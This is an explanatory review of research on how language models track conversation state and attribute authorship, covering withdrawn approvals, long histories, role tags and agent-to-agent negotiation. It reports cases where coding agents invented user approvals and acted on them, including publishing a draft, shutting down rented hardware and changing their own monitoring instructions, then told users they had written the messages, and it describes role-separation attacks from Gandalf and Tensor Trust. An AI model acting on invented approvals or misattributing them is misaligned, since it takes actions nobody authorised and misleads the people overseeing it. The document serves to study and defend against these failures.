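By analogy, a model that handled approvals like objects in boxes would make three kinds of mistake in the invoice channel. (An approval is not an object in a box, and Tang and colleagues tested nothing of the kind.)

- Sam Lee writes that he is withdrawing his approval of invoice 114, though he never had any to give. The model stops treating Dana's approval as valid.
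- Dana has approved invoices 114 and 115 and withdraws her approval of 115. The model drops both.
- Dana approves invoice 114, withdraws the approval and then approves it again. A model like CodeLlama-13B often treats it as still withdrawn, while one like Llama-3.1-70B almost never does.

In all three, the model cancels too much, contrary to the earlier prediction that withdrawn content would stay in force. An assistant that made this error would annoy a supplier, but the predicted error would lead it to pay an invoice that Dana had stopped.

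More direct evidence comes from conversations in which a user sets a rule and later changes it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tested seven models on five such scenarios. Given only the conversation, the models followed the old rule in one of 35 cases. This is encouraging, but with so few cases, the true rate could be as high as about 15%.

In a second condition, the researchers added a short list of the rules in force but deliberately left it out of date. The models then followed the old rule in 26 of the 35 cases (74.3%), even though the conversation still contained the user's change of mind. They never followed the old rule when the list was up to date. A harness that reminds the invoice assistant of its permissions at every step could therefore do harm if nobody updates the reminder when Dana withdraws her approval.

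*Lost with a Map* (2026) examined the internal states of eight models after a user had updated a value. Both the old and new values remained readable at the places where the user had mentioned them. At the point where the model had to act, a probe choosing between the two identified the current one little better than chance. The larger models were still better at choosing it themselves. They may work out which value is current in a way that this kind of probe doesn't detect.

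Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it worse at dropping instructions that the user has withdrawn. *StateWise* (2026) trained a model on conversations in which users add and withdraw constraints. The model learned to write out the current list of constraints, noting each withdrawal, and got the whole list exactly right on 92% of turns in conversations like those in its training. It also became better at keeping to constraints still in force. But on new kinds of conversation, the rate at which it went back to following withdrawn constraints rose from 0.130 to 0.246.

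The lists weren't the cause, since the rate was about the same for a model trained without them (0.277) and for one whose lists left out the withdrawn constraints (0.276). Even training on single messages, with no withdrawals, raised the rate to 0.164. The training data contained no examples of relapse, so training reinforced obeying constraints but gave no signal to stop obeying old ones.

The part of the prediction about withdrawals therefore holds only in some conditions. In a plain conversation, recent models usually stop using content that has been clearly withdrawn. Models are much more likely to keep using it when an outdated copy appears elsewhere in the input, and training them to obey can also have this effect.

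### Small models that match human readers

Drożdż and Heilbron found human-level tracking in a model with only 410 million parameters, which is surprising if larger models still lose track of pills in boxes. They gave the model and 48 people stories about someone tidying a room. In a typical story, Lila puts a bookmark into a bag and then moves it to a drawer.

The researchers tested tracking in two ways. In the explicit version, people and models had to give the object's final location. In the implicit version, people chose between two continuations, such as Lila later taking the bookmark from the drawer or from the box. For the models, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two continuations. People chose correctly 79.3% of the time. In the older Pythia family, accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and the 410-million-parameter model was already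 about as accurate as people.

Replacing the bookmark in the stories with invented words or absurd objects, such as a volcano, changed the models' accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so they weren't just guessing where objects like bookmarks usually go.

These results don't contradict the poor ones on boxes. Comparing two continuations is easier than listing everything in a box, and a random guess is right half the time. Models like Pythia, which weren't trained to answer questions, did no better than chance when they had to name the location themselves. The test also concerns where an object is, and in the published examples, the last clause that moves the object gives its final location. A model can therefore answer by finding that clause, without keeping a record of the whole room. Objects in the stories are moved but never removed, so a tag that wrongly applied to every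 box would never affect the answer.

The comparison with people is also limited because the readers had little time and apparently answered from memory, while a model always has the text in its input. Kim and Schuster report that they had no trouble with their own box task when they could reread the description.

Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that people's accuracy falls with a story's complexity, not its length. Each step up in complexity added objects, places or moves, and lowered the odds of a right answer by about 32%. The complex stories were also longer, but the effect remained after the researchers controlled for how recently the object had appeared. This is good evidence against simple forgetting, but weaker evidence about length itself, because they didn't compare long and short stories of equal complexity.

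### Histories of up to 512,000 tokens

Those stories were only a few sentences long, while an agent's history can fill hundreds of pages. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, tested 30 models on inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, and separated state tracking from recall, in which the answer appears somewhere in the text. (A third ability, learning patterns from many examples, is less relevant here.)

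Six tasks test state tracking:

- following balls under cups as someone swaps the cups
- counting coins in piles that grow, shrink and trade places
- working out which orders remain open in a market
- choosing the next command in a project with several parallel goals
- giving the current text of a file after a series of edits
- finding two edits that are in the wrong order

The tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had nearly perfect recall even at 512,000 tokens. On the cups, coins and market tasks at that length, they often did no better than a simple guess, such as assuming that each pile still has its original number of coins.

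The next table gives the models' average state-tracking scores at shorter lengths. Scores are in standard deviations from the average over all models and over lengths up to 128,000 tokens, so 0 is average and 2 is far above it.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
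| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.18 | 0.52 |
| Simple guess | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The five models score almost the same at 8,000 tokens, and their scores differ widely at 128,000. All five still clearly beat guessing at that length, but scoring above the average of these 30 models doesn't make a model reliable. On the cups task, for example, the average score was only 0.26 out of 1, and random guessing gets about 0.2. All three companies have released newer models since the test.

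The difference between the two abilities is starker in open models. The largest instruction-tuned Gemma 4 model scored 99.1% on recall at 128,000 tokens but −0.46 on state tracking, slightly worse than a simple guess. A developer who tested only whether this model could find facts in a long history would have no warning that it might get the current situation wrong.

In the coins task, about 10% of the changes normally swap two piles, and the rest add or remove a coin. When Yen and colleagues raised the share of swaps to 90%, scores on shorter inputs fell by as much as half. This fits the theory that changes whose sequence matters are harder to track than sums. In the market task, they listed the orders from latest to earliest, and most models' scores moved by less than three percentage points. A model that updated a running record as it read should find the reversed list much harder. The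 small difference fits Tang and colleagues' account, in which models gather what they need from all over the text.

Chain-of-thought helped less with such tasks than the theory might suggest. Yen and colleagues gave models about 16,000 extra tokens to reason before answering and told them not to solve the problem by writing code. At 8,000 tokens of input, the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-35B did better than the base model it came from (0.97 against 0.46), but at 16,000 it did worse (−0.23 against 0.29). Models often wrote out every swap in turn and ran out of tokens before they reached an answer. Giving some open models up to 32,000 tokens brought little further improvement.

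Part of the difficulty of the cups task is choosing what to write down. The text describes 100 tables with five cups each, but the question concerns only one table. On average, 99 of every 100 swaps are irrelevant, so a model that first picked out the right table's swaps would have a short list to work through. An agent allowed to run a program could use it to do the whole task, so these scores are a poor guide to such agents. A program helps less with ordinary messages, because someone has to interpret each one before anything can be counted.

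### Requests that arrive in pieces

Performance can also drop in conversations of only a few turns. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving math problems. They split each into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In the invoice channel, such a request might arrive as "What do we owe the supplier?", then "They charge 80 an hour", "It took 12 hours" and "We get 10% off". Together, these messages give a single answer, 864.

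All 15 models did worse when the request came in pieces over several messages, scoring on average 39% lower relative to their scores on the complete instruction. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main cause. The test was also somewhat generous, because a model could try several times and succeeded as soon as it gave a right answer.

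Much of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation 10 times and compared the best and worst runs. Near-best scores fell by only 16%, while the gap between near-best and near-worst scores more than doubled. Removing randomness from the models' word choice didn't solve this. For GPT-4o, it cut the gap from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the instructions were complete, but a gap of about 30 points remained when they came in pieces.

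Repeating what the user had said helped to some extent, as the average scores on four of the tasks show:

| How the user gave the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| In pieces, all in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| In pieces, one per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One per turn, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

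Restating everything in the last turn worked best, but in a real conversation nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last. Even with the restatement, both models scored well below what they achieved with the same information in a single message, so the earlier turns were evidently still hurting their performance.

Newer models still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33% when Laban's team ran new tests in early 2026. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. *TurnWise* (2026) also found that GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns than its single-message results would suggest.

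In the experiments by Laban and colleagues, the user only added information. *TRIAD* (2026) compares adding information with revising it, in searches that combine text and images. Spreading a request over several turns lowered the quality of the results in 39 of 40 comparisons, and the loss was concentrated in sessions where the user revised an earlier condition. Using only the latest message made the results worse in every comparison, because some earlier conditions still applied. A system has to keep those conditions and drop the ones the user has replaced, just as the invoice assistant has to remember Dana's other approvals when she withdraws one.

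Even when the user never revises anything, the model's own earlier answer can go out of date. Laban and colleagues found that models often attempted a full solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on that attempt after new information had arrived. For example, the assistant might say the company owes 960 before anyone has mentioned a discount, and later build on that figure. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and neglected the middle. Reasoning models did no better than other models. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which a model can later mistake for something the user asked for.

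## Telling who wrote which part of the conversation

Suppose the invoice assistant asks "Shall I pay it now?" and the next words in its input are "Yes, go ahead." The assistant should pay if Dana typed those words, but not if it wrote them itself, because then nobody has approved the payment. The model therefore has to work out who wrote the words, as well as what "it" refers to and whether an earlier approval still holds.

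### Four cues to an author

A model has four kinds of evidence about the author of a passage, and each can mislead it.

| Cue | In the invoice channel | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Role tag | The message has the user tag | The harness may have put its own text there |
| Position | A line right after a question is probably the answer | An automatic notice can arrive at the same point |
| Style | "Yes, go ahead" sounds like a colleague | The model can write that way too |
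| Explicit statement | The line begins "Dana:" | Anyone can type "Dana:" |

The tag doesn't prove who wrote a message, though it looks like the most reliable sign. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* notes that developers can write earlier assistant messages themselves, so those messages may not have come from Claude.

The user role is especially mixed. *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) examined the histories of 88 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of 17,305 entries with the user role, 86.4% contained tool output, which Anthropic's interface returns in that role, and only 13.3% looked like something a person might have typed. These figures come from one small private collection. Tool output has its own label inside the message, so the model can still recognize it, but the user role alone is weak evidence that a person wrote the message. In the same collection,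 user entries from OpenAI's Codex were mostly human input, because Codex records tool output separately.

A tag is also only a few tokens at the start of a message. The word "deploy" in the middle of a long message normally starts with the same vector whoever wrote it, so the model has to use attention to get the role from the tag.

### What models learn instead of roles

In ordinary conversations, the cues to who wrote what agree, so a model can behave correctly while ignoring the role tag. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) investigated which cues models use.

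One experiment used a GPT-3.5 model trained to resist users who try to override the system message. The same sentence, which lifted the system message's restrictions, appeared either in the user's message or in the system message itself. A model that distinguishes roles should refuse in the first case and often comply in the second, because the operator who wrote the restrictions is free to lift them. The trained model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. Before this training, it refused 100% and 74% of the time, respectively. The training had made the model less sensitive to who wrote the sentence, apparently because it had learned to react to the sentence itself.

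For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, now an old model, on about 2,300 harmless examples. In each, the system message set a task, and the user's text could be read either as material for that task or as a separate request. One task was to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothesis. For "What if humans could live forever?", the right reply was "Hypothetical", not an answer to the question. They then tested the model on attempts to get around a password check, which it hadn't seen in training. The share of attempts it resisted rose from between 0% and 10% to between 33% and 90%, depending on the set of attempts.

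However, the model hadn't learned to use the tags. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its replies stayed largely the same. It relied on the type of task instead. It treated a request to check grammar as an instruction even when the request was in the user message, because similar ones had appeared in system messages during training.

Adding examples with the roles swapped removed that shortcut, but the model then used another, favoring whatever came first in the text. In one test, it handled every case correctly when the key instruction opened the system message. When general remarks such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the instruction, still within the system message, accuracy fell below 50%. Similar remarks placed after the instruction reduced accuracy much less.

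To check that distance was responsible rather than the content of the remarks, the researchers inserted almost empty tokens in place of the remarks. They also tried keeping the text the same and changing only the position numbers the model receives with the tokens. In both cases, the farther the instruction seemed to be from the start, the less the model treated it as an instruction. Wang and colleagues suspect that models become very good at marking the first few tokens during their original training, which contains far less text with role tags.

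That shortcut would be useless in the invoice channel because, after the first day, Dana's messages and the assistant's are all far from the start.

### Moving the same line around

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) ran a much larger study on newer models in *Position, Role or Label?*. They point out that a system message normally comes first, has the system tag and reads like a policy, so any of these three features could be the reason a model ignores it. They kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied how it reached the model.

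The researchers wrote 1,080 scenarios, each with up to five instructions that no single reply could follow at once. For example, the operator's policy might specify one capitalization style for field names while the user, a tool result and a saved note each specify another. A program checked which instruction each reply followed. The 14 open models ranged from 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. Most ran both with and without written-out reasoning, giving 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting, which produced almost 1.9 million replies.

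The next table gives the range for each family, as a share of the replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

| | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two lines wins, both in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two lines wins, in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Operator's line, sent first, beats a later line | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

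When both lines were in one message, the models nearly always favored the first. Putting the same lines in separate messages made them favor it 20 to 61 percentage points less often, so message boundaries clearly affect the models. The effect of the role tags varies by model family. The Qwen models mostly favored a later line over the operator's, while the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank roles, usually followed the operator.

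Laddha and colleagues also compared a real system message with the same text in a user message, labeled as the operator's policy. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the policy prevailed less often in the real system message in all 26 combinations, by 6 to 49 points. The system tag itself may not be the cause, because the chat formats also put the tool descriptions in the system message. The policy therefore sat beside those descriptions when it was in the system message and after them when it was in the user message. The drop didn't appear in any combination for formatting tasks, which had no such tools.

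The cases where the operator's line came last give better evidence that a tag can matter. The gpt-oss models followed that line over the competing one 88% of the time with the real tag, and 54% to 63% of the time with labelled text.

All these figures measure which instruction the model followed, which is only indirect evidence of whether it attributed each line to the right author. A model could attribute both lines correctly and still follow the later one. By a keyword count, at most 3% of the replies that chose between two lines pointed out the conflict or hedged.

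The wording of a message can affect a model separately from its role tag. Laddha and colleagues cite work by Geng and colleagues in which phrases such as "CEO requires" in a user message influenced models more than the real system role did. They also cite a 2026 study by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, which used probes and found that a passage's style can outweigh its tag inside the model.

### "No, that was your message"

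Users of coding agents have run into this problem in ordinary use. Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, describes two cases from January. In one, Dwyer asked Claude Code to preview an article and list its five worst errors. Claude listed five typos, wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." and then published the draft with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

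The other case was a search for cheap flights. Claude asked whether to rerun the search for the missing routes, then answered in Dwyer's voice, saying "That's enough, thanks!" and promising to check the Paris route by hand. The record now contained a decision and a promise that Dwyer had never made.

*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) added more cases in April. In one, Claude told itself to shut down a user's rented H100, an AI chip, and then attributed the order to the user. In another, it asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and took its own question as approval to save the changes.

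The same month, Edward James Young's *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* (2026) described agents that Young and a colleague had left running in a loop to monitor the training of other models. Between checks, Claude sometimes wrote itself a message beginning "Human:" and acted on it. Some contained instructions to change how it was monitoring, and it followed them. Young saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

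Other products that use Claude had related problems. In May, a user of the code editor Cursor reported in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* that the agent had offered options A, B and C and then received a message choosing B. The user hadn't sent that message, which was in Chinese and included a date and time. The team behind Bolt, a tool for building apps, found Opus 4.7 producing text in the style of system messages and attributed this to a formatting fault in the model's output. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), a page by someone who sells a handbook on such failures, cites a report of Opus 4.8 inventing a user instruction after the harness had cancelled several tool calls.

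All of these are case reports, mostly from people who posted because the failure annoyed them. They show that it happens in real work, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

### Three explanations

Dwyer at first blamed the harness, which might have labelled Claude's internal reasoning as user messages. That would explain Claude's confidence, since it would have read the label correctly. Harnesses do make this kind of mistake. Cursor's staff confirmed that their software sometimes added a message telling the model to continue an interrupted reply when nothing had interrupted it. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Code had treated messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as keyboard input.

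But a labelling fault can't fully explain Dwyer's cases. A harness might insert "continue", but it can't compose a comment on the price of flights from Amsterdam to Johannesburg, so the model must have written that, whatever label the comment received afterward. The tone also doesn't fit notes made while reasoning, because people don't thank themselves and promise to check the rest by hand.

More likely, the model wrote the user's turn itself. A language model can continue either side of a conversation, though it normally stops at the end of its own message. If it has to write more after asking a question, the obvious continuation is an answer. A commenter on Young's post shared a transcript that closely fits this explanation. Claude asked whether to commit its changes. Before the person could reply, a notice that a background agent had finished gave Claude another turn, and it wrote "Yes,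 please commit." The harness displayed the invented approval with the same bullet as Claude's messages, not with the sign it put beside typed input.

Young's messages beginning "Human:" also fit this account, as does Cursor's case, where staff confirmed as a separate fault that the model was copying the tags for user messages into its own output. The nearest thing to an explanation from Anthropic, Claude's developer, is another line in the release notes. The company changed Claude Code's background notices to state that no human input had occurred, so that the agent wouldn't act on "fabricated in-transcript approvals".

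Claude wrote the message and later made a second error by telling Dwyer that he had sent it. If the harness stored the text under the assistant tag, the tag marked it as Claude's, but its style and its position just after a question both suggested that it was Dwyer's. The controlled studies make it plausible that a model would rely on style and position over the tag. In the commenter's case, Claude readily agreed that the message wasn't the user's once the user objected, but what a model says afterward about its own mistake is poor evidence of what caused it.

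This account doesn't explain why Claude took "Shall I commit this progress?" for approval, since that is an assistant's question in an assistant's style. Either the harness had mislabelled it, or the model had lost track of who asked. We can't tell which from screenshots, because they show what the harness displays, not the tokens the model received.

The remaining explanation is that tracking weakens as a conversation nears the limit of the context window. Dwyer mentions this in an update, along with reports of similar behavior on ChatGPT's website, which made him less sure that Claude Code's harness was the cause. This would fit the general decline in state tracking over long inputs. But the published cases seldom include how full the window was, and Young's loops were repetitive and unattended as well as long. Length alone doesn't explain where an invented message comes from, though it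 might make the model more likely to write one or less likely to recognize it later.

A known fault in Claude Code's memory can't explain the January cases, because Anthropic introduced the change that caused it on March 26, according to Willison (2026) in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The change repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and Anthropic says that Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing.

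On the whole, the evidence suggests that the model itself writes the invented user messages, and that the harness sometimes gives it the opportunity. How often this happens is still unknown. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to "hallucinate inputs", but that phrase could cover invented tool results as well as invented user messages.

### Marking every token

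If a few tokens of tag at the start of a message are too weak a signal, one remedy is to mark every token. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) takes each token's embedding, the vector it starts out with, and adds a second vector that depends only on the role, with one each for system, user, data and output. *ASIDE* (2025) uses two categories, instructions and data, and rotates the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed amount:

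```
ordinary model:               E(token)
segment embedding:            E(token) + S(role)
ASIDE, token in instruction:  E(token)
ASIDE, token in data:         R · E(token)
```

*E* looks up the token's usual vector, *S* looks up the role's vector, and *R* is the rotation, which changes a vector's direction but not its length. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) builds on the first method by giving each role another learned vector, which a later component uses.

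Role vectors would mark every word of "Please deploy" as output from the start if the model had written it and the harness supplied the right role.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to have the software mark each token's source outside the text. A token's position number doesn't show where the token came from. Role tags belong to the same vocabulary as the rest of the text, so anyone who can get one into the input can produce a perfect copy. A mark outside the text avoids both problems, and the paper cites ASIDE as an early example. But the paper's argument requires the mark to pass through every layer unchanged, which adding or rotating a vector at the input doesn't guarantee by itself.

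It is also hard to tell whether a model uses the mark to identify authors. Wang and colleagues say segment embedding gets strong results on standard attack tests, but their GPT-3.5 experiment showed that a model can do well on such tests by recognizing attacks. They suggest trying the method on their own tests instead.

Their own remedies don't change the architecture. One is the training on role-swapped examples, and the other puts a gap in the position numbers between the system and user messages. If the system message ends at position 8, the user's message begins at 521 instead of 9, and the order inside each message stays the same. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B resisted each set of attempts to trick a model, which came from players of two online games, Gandalf and Tensor Trust.

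| Test set | Before training | Original examples | Original examples, with gap | Swapped examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarization | 10% | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| Gandalf, ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 4% | 33% | 62% | 96% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 37% | 72% |

Swapped examples helped more than the gap did, but they also led the model to favor the start of the text. Combining them with the gap reduced that problem in both Llama and Gemma. Accuracy on ordinary password checks fell only slightly with this gap, from 98% to 96%. A simpler idea, training the vectors of the role tags themselves, changed the results by at most five points in either model.

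A single gap suits an input with one system message and one user message. A channel where people, tools and the assistant alternate hundreds of times would need a different arrangement, and Wang and colleagues didn't test one.

### Checking approval outside the model

A harness receives the input itself, so it doesn't have to infer who typed it. It can therefore require approvals to arrive through the channel a person uses, and ignore any that exist only as text.

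Anthropic has moved Claude Code in this direction. Messages from scheduled tasks and other programs now count as notifications and can no longer approve a pending action in auto mode, where the agent carries out many actions without asking first. Since November 2026, according to Anthropic, add-on scripts in cloud sessions of Cowork, a related product, can't replace the user's answer to a question from Claude before the model reads it. These rules hold even if the model is confused. The new wording of the background notices is weaker protection, because the model still has to interpret it correctly. The release notes don't report how much any of the changes reduced errors.

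Harnesses also need somewhere to put their own notices. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* says that Claude treats user messages as coming from the end user, and that developers can add system messages partway through a conversation for facts such as a changed file. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the guide warns against putting a notice and the user's words in the same block.

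Position still matters in commercial systems, including the same two models. Anthropic trained them to resist instructions hidden in tool results, and they may ignore a genuine system message that comes right after a tool result. When a user types something while a tool is running, the guide therefore advises developers to send it as a user message after the tool's output.

For the invoice assistant, the harness could refuse to release a payment until someone logged in as Dana had pressed a button for invoice 114. An invented "Yes, go ahead" would then not release the payment, whichever explanation is right. This protects only the actions that someone has thought to put behind the check. Dwyer had been running his agents with permission prompts switched off, so Claude could act on the invented order and publish the draft without his approval. A check on deployment would have stopped the publication,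 but Claude would still have treated keeping the typos as Dwyer's instruction.

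## Keeping its own role when talking with other models

Suppose the supplier also has an AI assistant, and the company's assistant has to agree with it on a discount for invoice 114. Each harness normally puts its own model's messages under the assistant tag and the other model's under the user tag, so the two models receive the same exchange with opposite tags.

| Message | Tag for the company's model | Tag for the supplier's model |
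|---|---|---|
| "Could you take 10% off?" | Assistant | User |
| "I can offer 5%." | User | Assistant |

When a model talks with another model, the role tags still correctly show who is speaking, but the other cues are weaker than with a person. People seldom write like an assistant, and they usually object when a model starts playing their part, whereas another model writes in the same polite, tidy style and may play along. In a negotiation, the user tag can also mislead the model, because training teaches models to help whoever writes under that tag, even when they should be bargaining with that party.

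### Customers that start selling

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied agents that drop their assigned role and take on their partner's language, viewpoint or aims. One agent had to buy a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies from another. Each had private aims and tools, and saw only the other's messages. In the hotel test, the customer could spend up to $150 a night and gained a point for every dollar it saved, while the hotel gained points for profit. The researchers tried 22 models and reasoning settings as the customer against three sellers, in more than 2,500 conversations.

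The echoes varied a lot in seriousness. After completing a booking, a customer running Gemini 2.5 Pro told the hotel, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!", which was odd but harmless. In another conversation, a supplier had no details of some battery cells, so the customer, running OpenAI's reasoning model o3, wrote the sales offer itself, for 100,000 cells at $3.20 each.

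An echo can even help the customer. One car dealer asked $35,500 for a car and another $500 for a backup camera. The customer replied, as if it were the dealer, that it could include the camera for a total of $35,000, and the dealer agreed.

GPT-4o checked each completed conversation for echoes, using a description of both roles. It identified whether either agent had spoken like its partner, which one, and in which message it first did so. Human reviewers agreed with its verdict 91.1% of the time. However, the absolute rates depend on which model is the judge, since GPT-4o flagged 28.0% of one sample and GPT-4.1 flagged 46.2% of the same sample. The verdict is also only yes or no, so a stray welcome counts as much as an invented sales offer.

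The next table shows how far the rate varied among the three kinds of sale for four of the customer models.

| Customer's model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 2% | 10% |

Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that training causes the differences in how often models echo. One reason is that models echoed more often when playing customers than when playing sellers, and assistants learn to serve customers but seldom practice being customers. Size doesn't explain the differences, since the small open model Llama-3.1-8B echoed in 11.5% of conversations, far less than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

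That leaves two possible explanations when a model playing a customer produces the line "Is there anything else I can assist you with today?" It may be copying its partner, or it may be reverting to the assistant role. In a sale, both lead to the same words, so a test in which two customers talk to each other would help to distinguish them.

The researchers also tested a medical consultation, where echoing was rarer. It occurred in 2% of conversations with GPT-5 as the patient, 15% to 18% with the Gemini models and 30% with Llama-3.1-8B. One patient agent began interpreting its own blood sugar readings for the doctor, calling them "your" readings. This doesn't settle the question either, because a doctor also gives help and advice.

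### What longer talks, reasoning and a new reply format changed

On average, the first echo came at turn 7.6. Shekkizhar and colleagues take this as a hint that the role instructions lose influence as a conversation grows. But conversations with an echo lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so many echoes came near the end, when the parties confirm the deal and say goodbye, and when a customer and a hotel clerk sound most alike. Separating the effect of length from that of the deal's stage would require testing long negotiations that are still far from closing.

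Reasoning before each reply made little difference to how often models echoed, meaning that they took on their partner's role. Models without reasoning did so in 37.7% of conversations and reasoning models in 32.8%, and the rate was almost identical at low, medium and high reasoning effort. In one case, o3 correctly identified its role in its reasoning ("As a customer agent") but then drafted a supplier's proposal.

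Stronger instructions didn't remove the problem. The most explicit prompt told the model playing the customer that it represented only the customer's interests and wasn't responsible for the hotel's success. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate stayed between 64% and 73% with every prompt.

Changing the reply format worked better. Each agent had to fill in two fields, first a short description of its role and then its message, and the software passed only the message to the partner. With this format, the GPT and Claude Sonnet models echoed in about 9% of conversations. The researchers left out Gemini because of technical problems with the format, so the 9% isn't comparable with the rates of up to 70% elsewhere in the study. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had low rates to begin with.

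The format makes the model restate its role just before it speaks. An earlier attempt put a reminder of the role in the wrong place, at the end of the agent's own previous message, where the harness added it every few turns. The models then copied the reminder into their messages to their partners. In one case, the copied reminder came right after the model playing the customer had confirmed a reservation as if it worked for the hotel.

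### Evidence from 2026

The newest model tested in *Echoing* was GPT-5, which is now several generations old. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) partly replicates the finding with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. One model played a person seeking advice and another gave the advice. When the harness simply joined the messages into one labelled history, human reviewers found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models.

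Luo and Laban then stored each message with its actual speaker and relabelled the history for each agent, marking its own messages "self" and the rest "partner". The reviewers found no echoing in the resulting conversations. A language model judge still flagged 3% to 24% of them, which is a reason for caution about any rate based on such a judge.

This is good evidence that ambiguous labels can cause echoing, but they can't be the only cause. The agents in *Echoing* still echoed even though each one apparently saw its own words under the assistant tag, which is where the code for the failed reminder looks for them.

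Speech models also have trouble keeping their roles. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) had speech models talk to each other and found that one, PersonaPlex, stayed in its role in only about half its runs. It spent much of the early time on small talk, so a model can leave its role without taking its partner's. A partner that kept changing the subject made another model, Raon, hold its role more firmly.

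The most recent evidence is *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), which examines more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organizations. The agents used models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. None of the 20 types of failure in the paper is an agent taking its partner's role. The team would probably have recognized this failure, since the lead author also led the work on echoing.

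Newer models may therefore echo less, but the setup had also changed. These agents sent and received messages through tools, so a partner's words didn't arrive as an ordinary user message. Much of the work was also preparing documents and records. The study lists which failures occur but not how often, and its automatic tagging may have missed some.

The paper describes a milder failure related to echoing, in which agents keep their role but put the other side's satisfaction first. One shopping agent saw that a merchant's claim to be out of stock contradicted a warehouse list showing available units, but gave up on the purchase anyway. A judge checking whether the customer talks like a seller would miss this failure.

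### A partner's memory without a message around it

In all of these tests, the partner's words arrive as separate messages. Xu (2026) removed that separation in *Mine or Yours?*. As a model reads, a key-value cache stores its attention keys and the content that attention copies. Some systems let one model read another's cache directly instead of exchanging text.

Xu gave two copies of the same model different cards about choosing a delivery service. One copy, Lambda, had to choose the fastest service, and the other, Theta, the most reliable. Only Lambda's card mentioned a $6 surcharge on Thursdays. After Theta had read its own card, Xu let its attention heads read Lambda's cache as well, laid over Theta's own at the same token positions. Each head then combined the two:

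```
output = own + β · (partner − own)
β      = w · Z_partner / (Z_own + w · Z_partner)
```

Here *own* and *partner* are what the head would read from each cache alone, *Z* is the total attention a cache receives before scaling, and *w* is the partner's weight. If both caches receive equal attention, the partner contributes half the output at equal weight (*w* = 1) and two-thirds at double weight (*w* = 2).

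Xu then asked Theta which priority it had received at the start. The table shows how often it gave Lambda's.

| What Theta received from Lambda | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Cache over its own, equal weight | 49.3% | 49.1% |
| Cache over its own, double weight | 95.8% | 85.1% |
| Cache in front of its own, equal weight | 5.0% | 43.4% |
| Signed text message | 0% | 0% |
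| Unsigned text message | 14.6% | 0% |

With the caches linked, Theta also gave the right surcharge in every answer, so Lambda's information was reaching it. But Theta did not reliably connect the information with its owner. A rate of about 49% is what one would expect from a model that ignores ownership entirely, because each priority was Theta's own in half the trials. When the two copies swapped priorities, the same priority still tended to win.

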